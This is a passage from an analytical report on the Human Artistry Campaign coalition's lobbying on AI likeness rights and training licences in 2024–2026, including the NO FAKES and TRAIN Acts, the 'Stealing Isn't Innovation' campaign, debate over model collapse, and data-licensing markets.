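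The injured person could claim from the violator either the sums below or their actual losses plus the violator's profits, whichever was greater.

| Violator | For publishing a replica | For distributing a replica-making tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |
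| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |

A website that ignored the rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 showings of one fake video. A complainant would owe at least $25,000 for knowingly sending a false notice, which would include sending one without reviewing the material in good faith. Labelling a fake as AI-generated would not be a defence.

The exceptions cover news and sports reports, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses. Documentaries and biographical films, even partly fictionalised ones, may use replicas unless viewers would wrongly believe the real person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit fakes.

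The bill would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except claims under laws that already existed on 2 January 2025, so Tennessee's Act would survive. States without such a law by then generally could not pass one for expressive works, but they could still pass laws on sexual or election-related fakes. The baseball union's company had asked for a federal minimum that any state could exceed, which the bill only partly provides.

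The Human Artistry Campaign (2025) endorsed the NO FAKES Act on the day it was reintroduced. In its release, the campaign correctly said that the bill preserved existing state claims but didn't mention the limit on new ones. It also listed OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Adobe and IBM as supporters of the bill. The Authors Guild, a coalition member, was suing OpenAI over AI training at the time. OpenAI could support the bill without weakening its position in that case, because the bill requires no permission for training and protects general-purpose tools.

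In May 2025 the country singer Martina McBride testified for the bill at a Senate hearing, alongside witnesses from the RIAA and YouTube. The timeline in the Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act* lists no vote that year. Critics objected to the bill's effects on free speech, and its sponsors introduced a revised text in 2026.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

The coalition's main bill on AI training was much narrower. Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in November 2024, and the coalition endorsed it, according to his office's *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024). It would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work, but it wouldn't require the developer to pay.

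According to a one-page summary from Senator Peter Welch's office, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), an owner who swore to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over the relevant records. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

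That presumption would help with the first step of a lawsuit, proving that copying took place. The developer could still argue fair use. A photographer would also need some reason to suspect a particular company before asking.

In October 2024 the coalition also gathered signatures for a one-sentence public statement that called unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign seeks signatures for AI Training statement* (2024) first reported more than 6,500 signatures, then updated the figure to 13,500.

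### What ten members asked the White House for

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. Ten coalition members replied jointly on 14 March in RIAA's *Comments on the Request for Information* (2025), which an RIAA lawyer signed. Seven were music organisations, including the RIAA and the music publishers' association. The others were SAG-AFTRA, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, and the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees.

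They restated the coalition's seven principles and asked the government to insist that AI companies get licences before training on copyrighted work. They wanted owners and developers to negotiate those licences without regulation. They also wanted developers to get permission before using a person's name, image, likeness or voice in training, which the NO FAKES Act would not require.

The ten groups opposed any new exception to copyright for AI. They also asked the United States to argue against "text and data mining" exceptions abroad, which let people copy works for automated analysis. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have such exceptions. The groups called them "regulatory overreach", which is strange because the exceptions remove a legal restriction. They presumably chose the phrase to suit an administration that disliked regulation.

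Their main legal evidence was the trial court's ruling a month earlier in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which they said "confirmed that licensing is required" for training on copyrighted content. This overstated the ruling, which concerned a search tool that generated no text.

The groups' commercial evidence was better. OpenAI had already signed licences with the Financial Times, the Associated Press, Condé Nast and others, so developers could evidently negotiate with at least some large copyright owners. The groups also argued that models get worse when trained on the output of other models, which gives developers a reason to pay for human work.

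The groups said existing copyright law was sufficient, but they added in a footnote that Congress might one day need to create a new exclusive right over the "ingestion" of works by AI models. The footnote is in tension with the rest of the document, because owners wouldn't need such a right if training always infringed copyright.

The comments also supported the TRAIN Act, the NO FAKES Act and labels on purely AI-generated content. The ten groups complained that state likeness laws were inconsistent and hard for developers to follow. Technology companies were making the same complaint about state AI laws in general, and Congress was about to act on it.

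### The letter of 23 May 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One provision would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The next day, coalition members sent the Senate leaders of both parties a letter, published as Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

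They argued that the provision would endanger state laws against deepfakes, along with proposals to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It would also block states from making developers disclose their training material, and without disclosure creators would struggle to prove that anyone had copied their work.

Their best argument was that Congress usually sets a minimum level of federal protection before it overrides the states, and this provision set none. The letter was therefore consistent with the coalition's support for the NO FAKES Act, which also displaces some state law but replaces it with a federal right.

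The letter is weaker on copyright. The signatories cited the Copyright Office for the view that many forms of unlicensed training were already illegal, but left out its finding that training will often be transformative.

The letter's second paragraph says that "more than 180 organizations have united" in the coalition, and it mentions journalists, photographers and athletes among the people they represent. Only 33 organisations signed:

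33 ÷ 180 ≈ 18%

About 24 of the 33 signers came from music. The others included SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, the stage actors' union and associations of voice actors, choreographers and literary agents. No players association or photographers' society signed, nor did the NewsGuild, the Authors Guild or the RIAA. Sixteen of the coalition's 45 founding members signed.

A signature is good evidence that an organisation agreed with the letter, or at least was willing to be seen agreeing. It doesn't show how much the organisation cared, because signing takes almost no effort. A missing signature is much harder to interpret. The RIAA didn't sign, but it was neither opposed nor neutral, since its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, publicly applauded when the Senate rejected the provision.

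Other absences may have similarly ordinary explanations. The letter went out a day after the House vote, so some organisations may not have had time to get board approval. Many members are foreign and had little reason to write to the United States Senate. Some American members may have preferred to lobby under their own names.

The players' unions had reason to sympathise, given the baseball union's stance on state protections, but the letter doesn't show that they helped write it or even read it. A Senate aide could fairly conclude that 33 organisations opposed the provision and that no member had publicly objected to the letter. The figure of 180 measures support for the seven principles, which don't mention preemption.

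### The Senate vote and the president's order

The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn first negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor, then abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to strike the whole provision. The coalition thanked Blackburn and Cantwell.

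Blackburn represents Tennessee and co-sponsored the NO FAKES Act, so musicians probably had some influence on her decision. But the letter from 33 arts organisations can't have been decisive by itself, because the provision had many other opponents. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had rallied Republican governors against it, and attorneys general from 40 states and territories had written to Congress, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

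The idea returned in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that more than 290 state legislators objected. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes another protest letter, from more than 250 organisations, including unions, parents' groups and artists.

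Congressional leaders left the block out of their compromise text in early December. Eleven arts and media unions welcomed the omission in a joint statement, *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025). They said they would support federal legislation but that stopping the states first was "an invitation for lawlessness". The Directors Guild of America and the Writers Guild of America East joined the statement, though neither had signed the May letter.

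Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws, three weeks after an early draft leaked, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Order Sets Up Fight Over State Laws* (2025) explained that the order relies on suing states and cutting their federal funding. A civil rights lawyer quoted by PBS argued that a president can't displace state laws by executive order.

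IATSE said it was "deeply alarmed", though it agreed with the order that the country needed a national framework and that federal policy should ensure respect for copyright. It also repeated the phrase about an invitation to lawlessness, so the unions were evidently sharing drafts or talking points. They appear to have coordinated this response through the AFL-CIO rather than the coalition.

### Likeness or training?

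The coalition's public letters, advertisements and endorsements show roughly where it put its effort before 2026. The table leaves out the founding principles and petition, which covered both subjects, and anything members did without using the coalition's name.

| Date | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Endorsed the No AI FRAUD Act | Likeness |
| February 2024 | Advertised for it in USA Today | Likeness |
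| March 2024 | Backed the ELVIS Act | Likeness |
| July 2024 | Endorsed the NO FAKES Act | Likeness |
| October 2024 | Gathered signatures for the training statement | Training |
| November 2024 | Endorsed the TRAIN Act | Training |
| April 2025 | Endorsed the revised NO FAKES Act | Likeness |
| May 2025 | Wrote to the Senate about state AI laws | Both |
| July 2025 | Endorsed the TRAIN Act again | Training |
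| Undated | Advertised for the NO FAKES Act in Politico | Likeness |

Six of the coalition's actions concerned likeness, three concerned the other issue, and one concerned both. The last item, a likeness action, comes from HITS Daily Double's *DEEPFAKE THIS!*, which is undated but gives the same membership figures the coalition used in 2025. Without that item, the count is five to three. *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from the Office of Senator Peter Welch, records the July 2025 endorsement.

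This count gives a short quotation in a senator's press release the same weight as a newspaper advertisement with hundreds of famous names. Weighting the actions by cost would widen the gap, because both advertisements were about likeness.

The coalition probably cared at least as much about training as about likeness rights. It maintained that existing law required licences for training, so its members mostly needed judges to agree, and several were suing AI companies. But no general federal law protected likenesses, and new legislation could win support from technology companies as well as artists.

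This emphasis should have suited athletes better than almost anyone, but no players association appears among the governor's named supporters of the ELVIS Act, the ten groups that wrote to the White House or the 33 that wrote to the Senate.

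## The January 2026 launch and the argument over it

Until 2026 the coalition had focused most of its public effort on fighting fake voices and faces. Its largest campaign, about AI training, began on 22 January 2026 in newspapers, on social media and, according to the Authors Guild, at bus stations.

### The advertisement and the static

The New York Times carried the most prominent advertisement. IP CloseUp's *Celeb and Other Creators Denounce A.I. Theft* (2026) reports that the series of advertisements began on the front page that day and continued to appear afterwards. PetaPixel reproduced one design, with the slogan in heavy black type over handwritten signatures.

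Signatories all posted the same image of television static online. Moiya McTier, the coalition's senior adviser, said in the launch release that it stood for a future "bland and devoid of human creativity". Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026) reprinted the release. British musicians had tried a similar idea a year earlier, when more than 1,000 of them released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against a plan to loosen copyright for AI developers, according to Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*.

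The signed declaration is about 130 words long. The signatories accuse "some of the biggest tech companies" of building AI on American creators' work "without authorization or regard for copyright law", and call this "theft – plain and simple". They praise the AI companies that have taken licences and conclude that "it is possible to have it all". They name no company, bill or lawsuit.

The coalition asked for more in its release, though neither text covers everything in its seven founding principles:

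| Subject | Declaration | Launch release | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement of copyright | No | Yes | No |
| A right to opt out of training | No | Yes | Only through the demand for permission |
| Consent for voices and likenesses | No | No, though it lists deepfakes as a harm | Yes |
| Records of training material | No | No | Yes |

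The right to opt out partly duplicates the demand for licences. If a developer needs a licence for every work, an owner can already refuse to grant one. An opt-out matters more if the law allows training unless the owner objects, as European Union law broadly does for commercial developers. It also matters when the owner agrees to training but the artist doesn't, as can happen when a label owns a singer's recordings. The coalition claimed the right for "creators", which suggests that the singer would have it, but didn't explain how she would use it against her own label.

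The declaration's silence on voices and likenesses left athletes with little reason to care about it.

### Why January

Shape Advocacy gave the clearest explanation of the timing in its advance announcement, *Human Artistry Campaign – Stealing Isn’t Innovation*. It warned that some members of Congress were considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright, and it urged artists to stop them as British musicians had stopped "a similar move in the U.K." But according to the Copyright Alliance, the British government did not back down until March 2026, after the launch.

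Shape Advocacy didn't name a bill, but according to beSpacific's *Major publishers call on the US government to ‘Stop AI Theft’*, OpenAI and Google wrote to the US government in early 2025 urging it to let their models train on copyrighted material. In a statement quoted by PetaPixel, the coalition accused technology companies of seeking a legal change that would let them go on "stealing American artistry".

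The White House was also pressing for a national AI law. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws six weeks before the launch, and the order called for a federal framework that respected copyright. Congress had twice declined to override the states, but a third attempt looked likely, and a broad AI bill would have been an easy place to add a training exemption. The declaration's opening line about jobs, economic growth and exports reads as if written for legislators, as does the release's warning about "America's AI superiority".

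The coalition had another reason to hurry because judges were still deciding whether fair use covers training generative AI, and whichever side lost was likely to turn to Congress. Advertising can remind senators which voters and celebrities care about the question, though it can't properly influence judges.

Coalition members had also been preparing public opinion, and in December 2025 they ran a poll. The Copyright Alliance reports that 92% of Americans polled wanted stronger protections for "voice, likeness, and more". The members have a stake in the issue, and the headline result is more about likeness than AI training.

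### How many people signed

Reports of the launch give different totals for the number of supporters because the list grew during the day. An early version of TheWrap's report was titled *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt Among 700 Supporters*. The outlet then updated it as *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*, noting that the number had risen from 700 to more than 800 that Thursday.

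Other outlets reported the number of signatories at different times. Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* gave "over 700", and The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan, R.E.M, 700 other artists sign open letter* took its figure of about 700 from the trade paper Deadline. IPWatchdog counted "nearly 800" individual creators, and Sato (2026) gave a figure of around 800 in *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*.

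Anyone could still sign through the campaign's website. By 20 February two critics of the campaign put the list at nearly 1,000 artists. On 11 March a supporter gave a total of more than 1,000, but that included organisations, so it doesn't prove that 1,000 individuals had signed.

### Who recruited them, and whether any athlete signed

The Authors Guild recruited more visibly than any other member. It thanked 13 of its authors by name, among them Jodi Picoult, George Saunders and Jonathan Franzen, and invited the rest to "join the jam" of static. Most of the 13 were already suing OpenAI alongside the guild. IPWatchdog noted that the novelist Andrea Bartz also signed, although the judge in her case against Anthropic had found the training itself lawful.

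The American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumental players, publicised the launch in Allegro, the magazine of its New York branch. The German group Initiative Urheberrecht announced its support in *Stealing isn't innovation!* (2026). The Copyright Alliance, a separate organisation that represents copyright owners, also backed the campaign and became its main defender.

The coverage names several other organisations but doesn't describe what they did. No Film School lists SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America, the RIAA, the NewsGuild and the NFL Players Association as involved, and PetaPixel adds two photographers' societies. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, and his predecessor, Fran Drescher, both signed, so the actors' union probably did more than lend its name.

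Some of the stars who signed had already raised concerns about AI. Joseph Gordon-Levitt had helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, a separate group, a month before the launch, and Cate Blanchett supported it. Scarlett Johansson had threatened OpenAI with legal action in 2024 over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers, though that dispute was about her likeness and the declaration she signed was about AI training.

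These outlets named dozens of signatories, none of them athletes. The reporters chose names their readers would recognise, so the full list could include a lesser-known player, but they would probably have mentioned a famous one. IP CloseUp counts the NFL Players Association among the signers. These accounts don't name the baseball or hockey unions as signatories.

### The New York Times as carrier and supporter

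The Times was a partner in the campaign. Its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, announced that the paper was "supporting a public awareness campaign" against "the systematic theft of our work by A.I. companies". Shape Advocacy and Initiative Urheberrecht described the campaign as a joint effort with the Times and other media organisations. Maureen Dowd, a Times columnist, was among the early supporters.

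The coalition placed the advertisements, but it may have received the space free or at a discount. IP CloseUp couldn't establish how much of the cost the newspaper covered.

The Times had a lot of money at stake. It was suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company, and the litigation had cost it more than $20 million by June 2026, according to *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, the text of his speech to news executives. It also sells licences, including one to Amazon, Press Gazette reported. A public that regards unlicensed training as theft would help the paper in both its lawsuits and its licensing. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, summed up the commercial position that September as "They have to pay us," according to TheWrap.

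The Nation (2026) observed that Times publishers have rarely if ever taken a crusading stance, and that the news executives in Sulzberger's audience had a commercial interest in his crusade. The Times had already taken a step in that direction before the January campaign. In April 2025 it joined hundreds of publishers in a series of advertisements by the News/Media Alliance, a coalition member, with the line "Stealing is un-American", and nine months later the coalition called AI training "un-American" too.

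None of this makes the Times's argument wrong, and the Times disclosed its support. But a reader who saw the advertisement on the front page could easily have thought the Times was a neutral seller of ad space, when it was a plaintiff in the dispute. The Times also wanted AI companies to pay for "our work" while its own reporters, through the NewsGuild, were trying to get the Times to share such payments with them.

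### What Hogg and Garcia objected to

The fullest criticism came a month later, when Hogg and Garcia (2026) accused the coalition of "sleight of hand" in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*. Luke Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Nicholas Garcia at Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for open access to creative works. They accepted that artists have legitimate worries about AI, but complained that a slogan had replaced the legal questions and that record labels and publishers would be the ones to profit.

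Keith Kupferschmid, the head of the Copyright Alliance, answered on 11 March in IPWatchdog with *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*. He called the two organisations "tech-aligned proxies" for "Big AI" but gave no evidence about their funding. Even if the label were accurate, it wouldn't settle the argument, since the Copyright Alliance also represents an industry.

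Hogg and Garcia pointed out that the word "theft" could refer to scraping material from the web, training a model on it, or selling a model that reproduces it. For example, one developer might get around a newspaper's paywall to copy articles, another might train on articles it obtained lawfully, and a third might run a chatbot that prints an article almost word for word. The first case raises questions about access and consent, the second about fair use, and the third about ordinary infringement. A law that dealt well with one of these cases could do nothing about the others.

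Kupferschmid replied that everyone had understood the slogan correctly, as a demand that "willing buyers and sellers" should license training. He is right that the text is less vague than his opponents claimed, because the declaration is about companies using work "to build AI platforms". But his answer means that the slogan applies to training, the most contested of the three acts. Even proven infringement isn't quite theft in American law. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in Dowling v. United States (1985), when it refused to treat bootleg Elvis Presley records as stolen goods under a federal criminal statute.

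Hogg and Garcia's best evidence was the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which found that training on books was fair use but taking pirated copies was not. The declaration does not distinguish between the two.

Kupferschmid didn't mention the ruling, which is the most serious omission in his reply. He could have answered that it came from a single trial judge and bound no other court, and he could have cited Thomson Reuters v. Ross, in which the trial court had rejected a fair use defence. Hogg and Garcia also left out the Ross case, so their account of the law was selective too. Given both rulings, the coalition could fairly have called unlicensed training legally risky, but it had no basis for telling readers that the matter was plain and simple.

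Hogg and Garcia predicted that compulsory licensing would favour the biggest companies, both the owners of large catalogues and the technology firms that can afford to deal with them. They expected small publishers, startups, researchers and independent artists to be "pushed to the margins".

Kupferschmid had a good answer to this. If training needs no licence, he wrote, independent artists will be even worse off, with "nothing to offer in a negotiation". A wedding photographer is better off with a weak bargaining position than with none. But his answer covers only people who sell creative work, and he doesn't discuss what licensing would cost buyers such as small startups or university laboratories.

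He also wrote that "multiple practical, effective ways" to license independent work on a large scale already exist, but he named none. He presumably had in mind the collecting societies that license songs to radio stations and bars, which can usually find out which songs a station played and pay accordingly. An AI developer trains a model on a large number of works together, and there is no agreed method for working out how much one photograph contributed to the result.

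Hogg and Garcia argued that the coalition's real legislative project was the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas, and that it would repeat the failures of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which websites remove material after a copyright complaint. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. In another case, a record label had a lecture by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig removed because it included short clips of music. They warned that a takedown system for faces and voices would apply to far more material, and that people would use it against authentic videos that embarrassed them.

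Kupferschmid said that the January campaign was about training and had nothing to do with the NO FAKES Act, on which the Copyright Alliance had taken no formal position. He is right about the declaration, but Hogg and Garcia were describing the coalition's agenda, and most of the coalition's public actions before 2026 concerned likeness.

He dismissed the toddler and the lecture as old, "cherrypicked" examples. That objection is fair, since two incidents can't show how often abuse happens, but he offered no figures of his own. He would have done better to cite the 2025 NO FAKES bill's penalty for knowingly false complaints. His opponents also overlooked an argument. Under the DMCA, an uploader can object in writing, and the website then restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. Under the 2025 bill, the uploader would have to sue, and someone who has posted a genuine video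 of a powerful person might well give up instead.

Kupferschmid also misread Hogg and Garcia on who should have protection. They had asked why the law should create ten-year licences "for each and every person", including children. He took this as a claim that "fewer people should get rights", but they had called for measures "that protect everyone". His complaint that they proposed no real alternative was more justified, because they gave deepfakes a single sentence in their list of solutions. Hogg and Garcia also exaggerated the danger of companies trading in people's identities, since the bill stops living people from selling the right itself and limits how long a licence can last.

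### Would unlicensed training cause model collapse?

The coalition told technology companies in its release that they were harming themselves. If creators can't earn a living, it argued, they will produce less, and new models will then have "nothing but synthetic material and slop on which to train". The result would be model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models progressively lose quality or variety.

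The effect is real. Suppose one picture in a hundred in a collection shows a rare bird, and a model trained on the collection generates 100 new pictures. Even if the model learns the proportions perfectly, so that each new picture has a 1% chance of showing the bird, there is a 37% chance that none of them will (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37). If none does, and the next model trains only on those pictures, it will have no examples of the bird to learn from. Over many rounds, common things replace unusual ones.

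*The Deterministic Horizon* is a recent theoretical treatment. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable, for data that follow a bell curve, when synthetic data completely replace real data in every generation. It measures the damage on a scale from 0, where the model's output has the same distribution as the original data, to 1, where the two have nothing in common. After T generations, the expected damage is at least

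1 − exp(−T²d ÷ 128πn)

where d is roughly the number of ways in which the data can vary and n is the smallest number of examples in any generation. With d at 1,000 and n at a million, the guaranteed damage is about 0.0002 after ten generations and 0.92 after a thousand. Real damage could come much sooner, because the formula gives only a minimum. What matters most for the coalition's claim is the condition. According to the same work, keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

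Developers have no reason to throw their real data away, and the next model can still train on *Pride and Prejudice* no matter how many novelists stop writing. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight different definitions of model collapse. It argues that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that delete all earlier data after each round, which it considers unrealistic. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan et al. kept the real data and added synthetic data to it, and their models remained stable. Performance slowly got worse when each new generation could train only on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

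The type of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation when models trained on a mix of natural text and synthetic paraphrases, but synthetic text in the style of textbooks produced some patterns that researchers associate with collapse. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't rule out problems that build up later. It also cites an earlier experiment in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on children's stories.

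*Dream machine* (2026) describes the mid-2026 evidence on models already on the market as "mixed", with some signs that developers had noticed the effect and were working around it. They can do this partly by filtering, as they already do with most of what they scrape.

So the coalition overstated the danger. Its argument is also incomplete, because a licence doesn't prevent slop. A music generator can flood the internet with songs just as fast whether or not its developer paid for the recordings used to train it. Licensing would help only if the fees kept enough people making new work, or if the contracts gave developers a supply of material they knew was made by humans.

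Staleness is a stronger concern than collapse, especially for news. A model can't learn the result of next year's council election from old articles, so a reporter still has to attend the count. Levien made roughly this argument in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026), saying that without journalism and other creative work there "won't be anything to move through" the models. Sulzberger said in his speech that traffic to the largest American newspapers had fallen by more than 45% on average in four years. He blamed AI products that answer readers' questions directly, so most of that harm would come from outputs. A licence that covers only training might not address it, which is a practical reason to distinguish between Hogg and Garcia's three acts.

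### Do existing licences prove a workable market?

The coalition's other factual claim was that the many licences already signed show that AI companies "know the law and recognize the market". The licences clearly show that the companies recognize the market, but not that they think the law requires them to pay. A company may pay to avoid a lawsuit, to get articles from behind a paywall, or to receive clean files with accurate captions, and still believe that fair use would have protected it.

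An anonymous reader drew the opposite conclusion in a comment below IPWatchdog's launch report. If the market for licences is growing while other companies train for free, the reader argued, free training evidently doesn't destroy the market. This argument is incomplete because the market might have been much larger if nobody could train for free. Many buyers also signed while lawsuits were pending, so the threat of having to pay has probably supported prices.

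Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, provide the best figures on what the market looks like. They collected 73 publicly known deals for AI data:

| Feature | Deals out of 73 |
|---|---|
| News material | 26 |
| Images | 16 |
| OpenAI was the buyer | 24 |
| Price not public | 57 |
| Shares revenue with the people who made the material | 6 |

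The known prices add up to $677.3 million. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a public figure, $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the people who wrote the posts. News Corp's licence was worth roughly $250 million over five years, more than a third of the known total.

These numbers support both sides of the argument between Kupferschmid and his critics. Developers can buy licences when a seller has a large collection and a lawyer, but individuals hardly appear in the market except as suppliers to somebody else. The A.V. Club made the same point on launch day, writing that Disney could make a lucrative deal with OpenAI but most actors and novelists could not. Sulzberger said smaller news organisations have often received no offers. He estimated that less than half of 1% of private AI investment goes to the people and companies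 whose work developers need for their models, a guess based on the few deals with published prices.

A legal duty to take licences would strengthen the sellers, but it might not be enough. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market in which creators sell to an AI firm with the power to set prices. Scraping without payment weakens people's incentive to create. Licensing doesn't fully repair this, because a dominant buyer can pay too little to encourage the best amount of creative effort. The most original creators lose the most, because the firm prefers representative data and so values a typical photograph more than a strange one. This is a problem for the campaign, which promised to save the world from "AI sameness".

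Paying creators can also increase their displacement by AI. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical platform that sells creators' pictures and offers an image generator trained on them, much as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. Creators who leave the platform take their training data with them.

Suppose a photographer receives half the price of each picture sold, and needs $300 a year to make staying worthwhile. If the platform pays nothing for training, her pictures must bring in at least $600, and the platform has to price them so that customers keep buying. Otherwise she leaves and the generator gets worse. Now suppose that it must also give half the generator's revenue to its two photographers in equal parts. Once the generator earns $1,200, she gets $300 from that source alone:

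$1,200 × ½ × ½ = $300

She will now stay even if she never sells another picture. The platform can therefore raise the price of photographs and let customers switch to the generator. In the model, the weaker of the two creators loses all her sales this way, even though the generator has not become better or cheaper.

Both creators end up with more money than they would without compensation, and customers end up worse off. A stock photographer who cares only about income might be content with this. But the coalition promised to protect human creativity, and a photographer who lives on fees for old pictures may have little reason to take new ones. The result also assumes that creators can withdraw their data, which nobody can do once a model has trained on a scraped copy. It fails, too, if customers find the generator hard enough to use.

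The licences have meanwhile set coalition members against each other. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, two of the RIAA's biggest members, over their deals with the song generators Suno and Udio. The union says that its contract entitles musicians to payment when a label puts their recordings to a new use, that AI training is such a use, and that the labels paid nothing. Both labels asked the court to dismiss the suit. Universal says the contract clause covers only uses for which another union agreement already sets a rate. Warner accuses the union of using the court to gain an advantage in contract talks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

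That autumn the American Federation of Musicians started its own campaign. *Human Made Human Paid* demands consent, credit and compensation for musicians whose work trains AI. The January campaign had made similar demands of technology companies, and the musicians were now making them of record labels as well.

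## What the coalition gained and did not gain between March and December 2026

Two federal proposals addressed both of the coalition's aims in March 2026. On 18 March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, released a draft law that would protect people's likenesses and require licences for AI training. On 20 March the White House published recommendations to Congress that supported protection for likenesses but left the question of training to the courts.

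### The White House framework

The administration asked for nearly what the coalition wanted on likeness. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes its recommendation for a federal law against unauthorised AI replicas of a person's "voice, likeness, or other identifiable attributes", with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. "Other identifiable attributes" goes further than the NO FAKES Act, which covers only voices and visual appearance. The phrase is closer to the 2024 request by the baseball union's company for protection of nicknames and shirt numbers, though nothing suggests that the White House had athletes in mind.

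The administration agreed with the AI companies about training but did not ask Congress to write their view into law. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the administration believed training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws" but acknowledged that others disagree. The administration wanted judges to settle the matter and Congress to do nothing that would affect their decision.

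In January the coalition had warned that some members of Congress were considering an exemption for AI training. The White House was now advising them not to legislate on the question at all. This could ease the coalition's concern about an exemption, but it also meant advising against a law requiring licences.

The administration did suggest a voluntary licensing or collective rights system in which copyright owners could negotiate with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing on prices. If 5,000 wedding photographers jointly set a fee for AI training, a developer could accuse them of running a cartel. With an exemption, they could license all their pictures in one contract, much as a players' union licenses its members' likenesses.

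That would help, since AI companies mostly buy from sellers with large collections. But if training is fair use, a developer that has already scraped the photographs has little reason to pay for them, however well the photographers organise.

The framework also called for broad preemption of existing state AI laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Thirty-three coalition members had written to the Senate the year before to oppose such preemption.

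### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, runs to nearly 300 pages and also covers children's safety, data centres and political bias in chatbots. Under its copyright clause, copying or processing protected works without permission to train or develop AI would not be fair use (Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft incorporates the NO FAKES Act and would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work.

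Under the clause, the developer in the trading card example would lose its main defence once the photographer proved that it had copied the picture without a licence. Anthropic would also have needed licences for the printed books it bought and scanned, which Judge Alsup had found it could use for training without permission.

The clause is too broad, at least as Blackburn's office summarises it, because it isn't limited to generative models or commercial developers. A university group training a program to recognise hate speech in online comments would apparently need permission from everyone who wrote those comments.

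The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the clause for categorically ruling out fair use. The foundation, where Luke Hogg, a critic of the January campaign, works, also noted the tension between the draft and the White House framework. Blackburn had presented her draft as a way to put the president's policy into law, but on training it did what the White House had advised Congress not to do.

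Several coalition members supported it anyway. The table compares the supporters that Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) named on 22 April with the endorsers of the revised NO FAKES Act that her *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) listed a month later.

| Organisation | Named as backing Blackburn's draft? | Named as endorsing the 2026 NO FAKES Act? |
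|---|---|---|
| RIAA | Yes | Yes |
| National Music Publishers' Association | Yes | Yes |
| Authors Guild | Yes | Yes |
| News/Media Alliance | Yes | No |
| Copyright Alliance (separate from the coalition) | Yes | No |
| The coalition itself | No | Yes |
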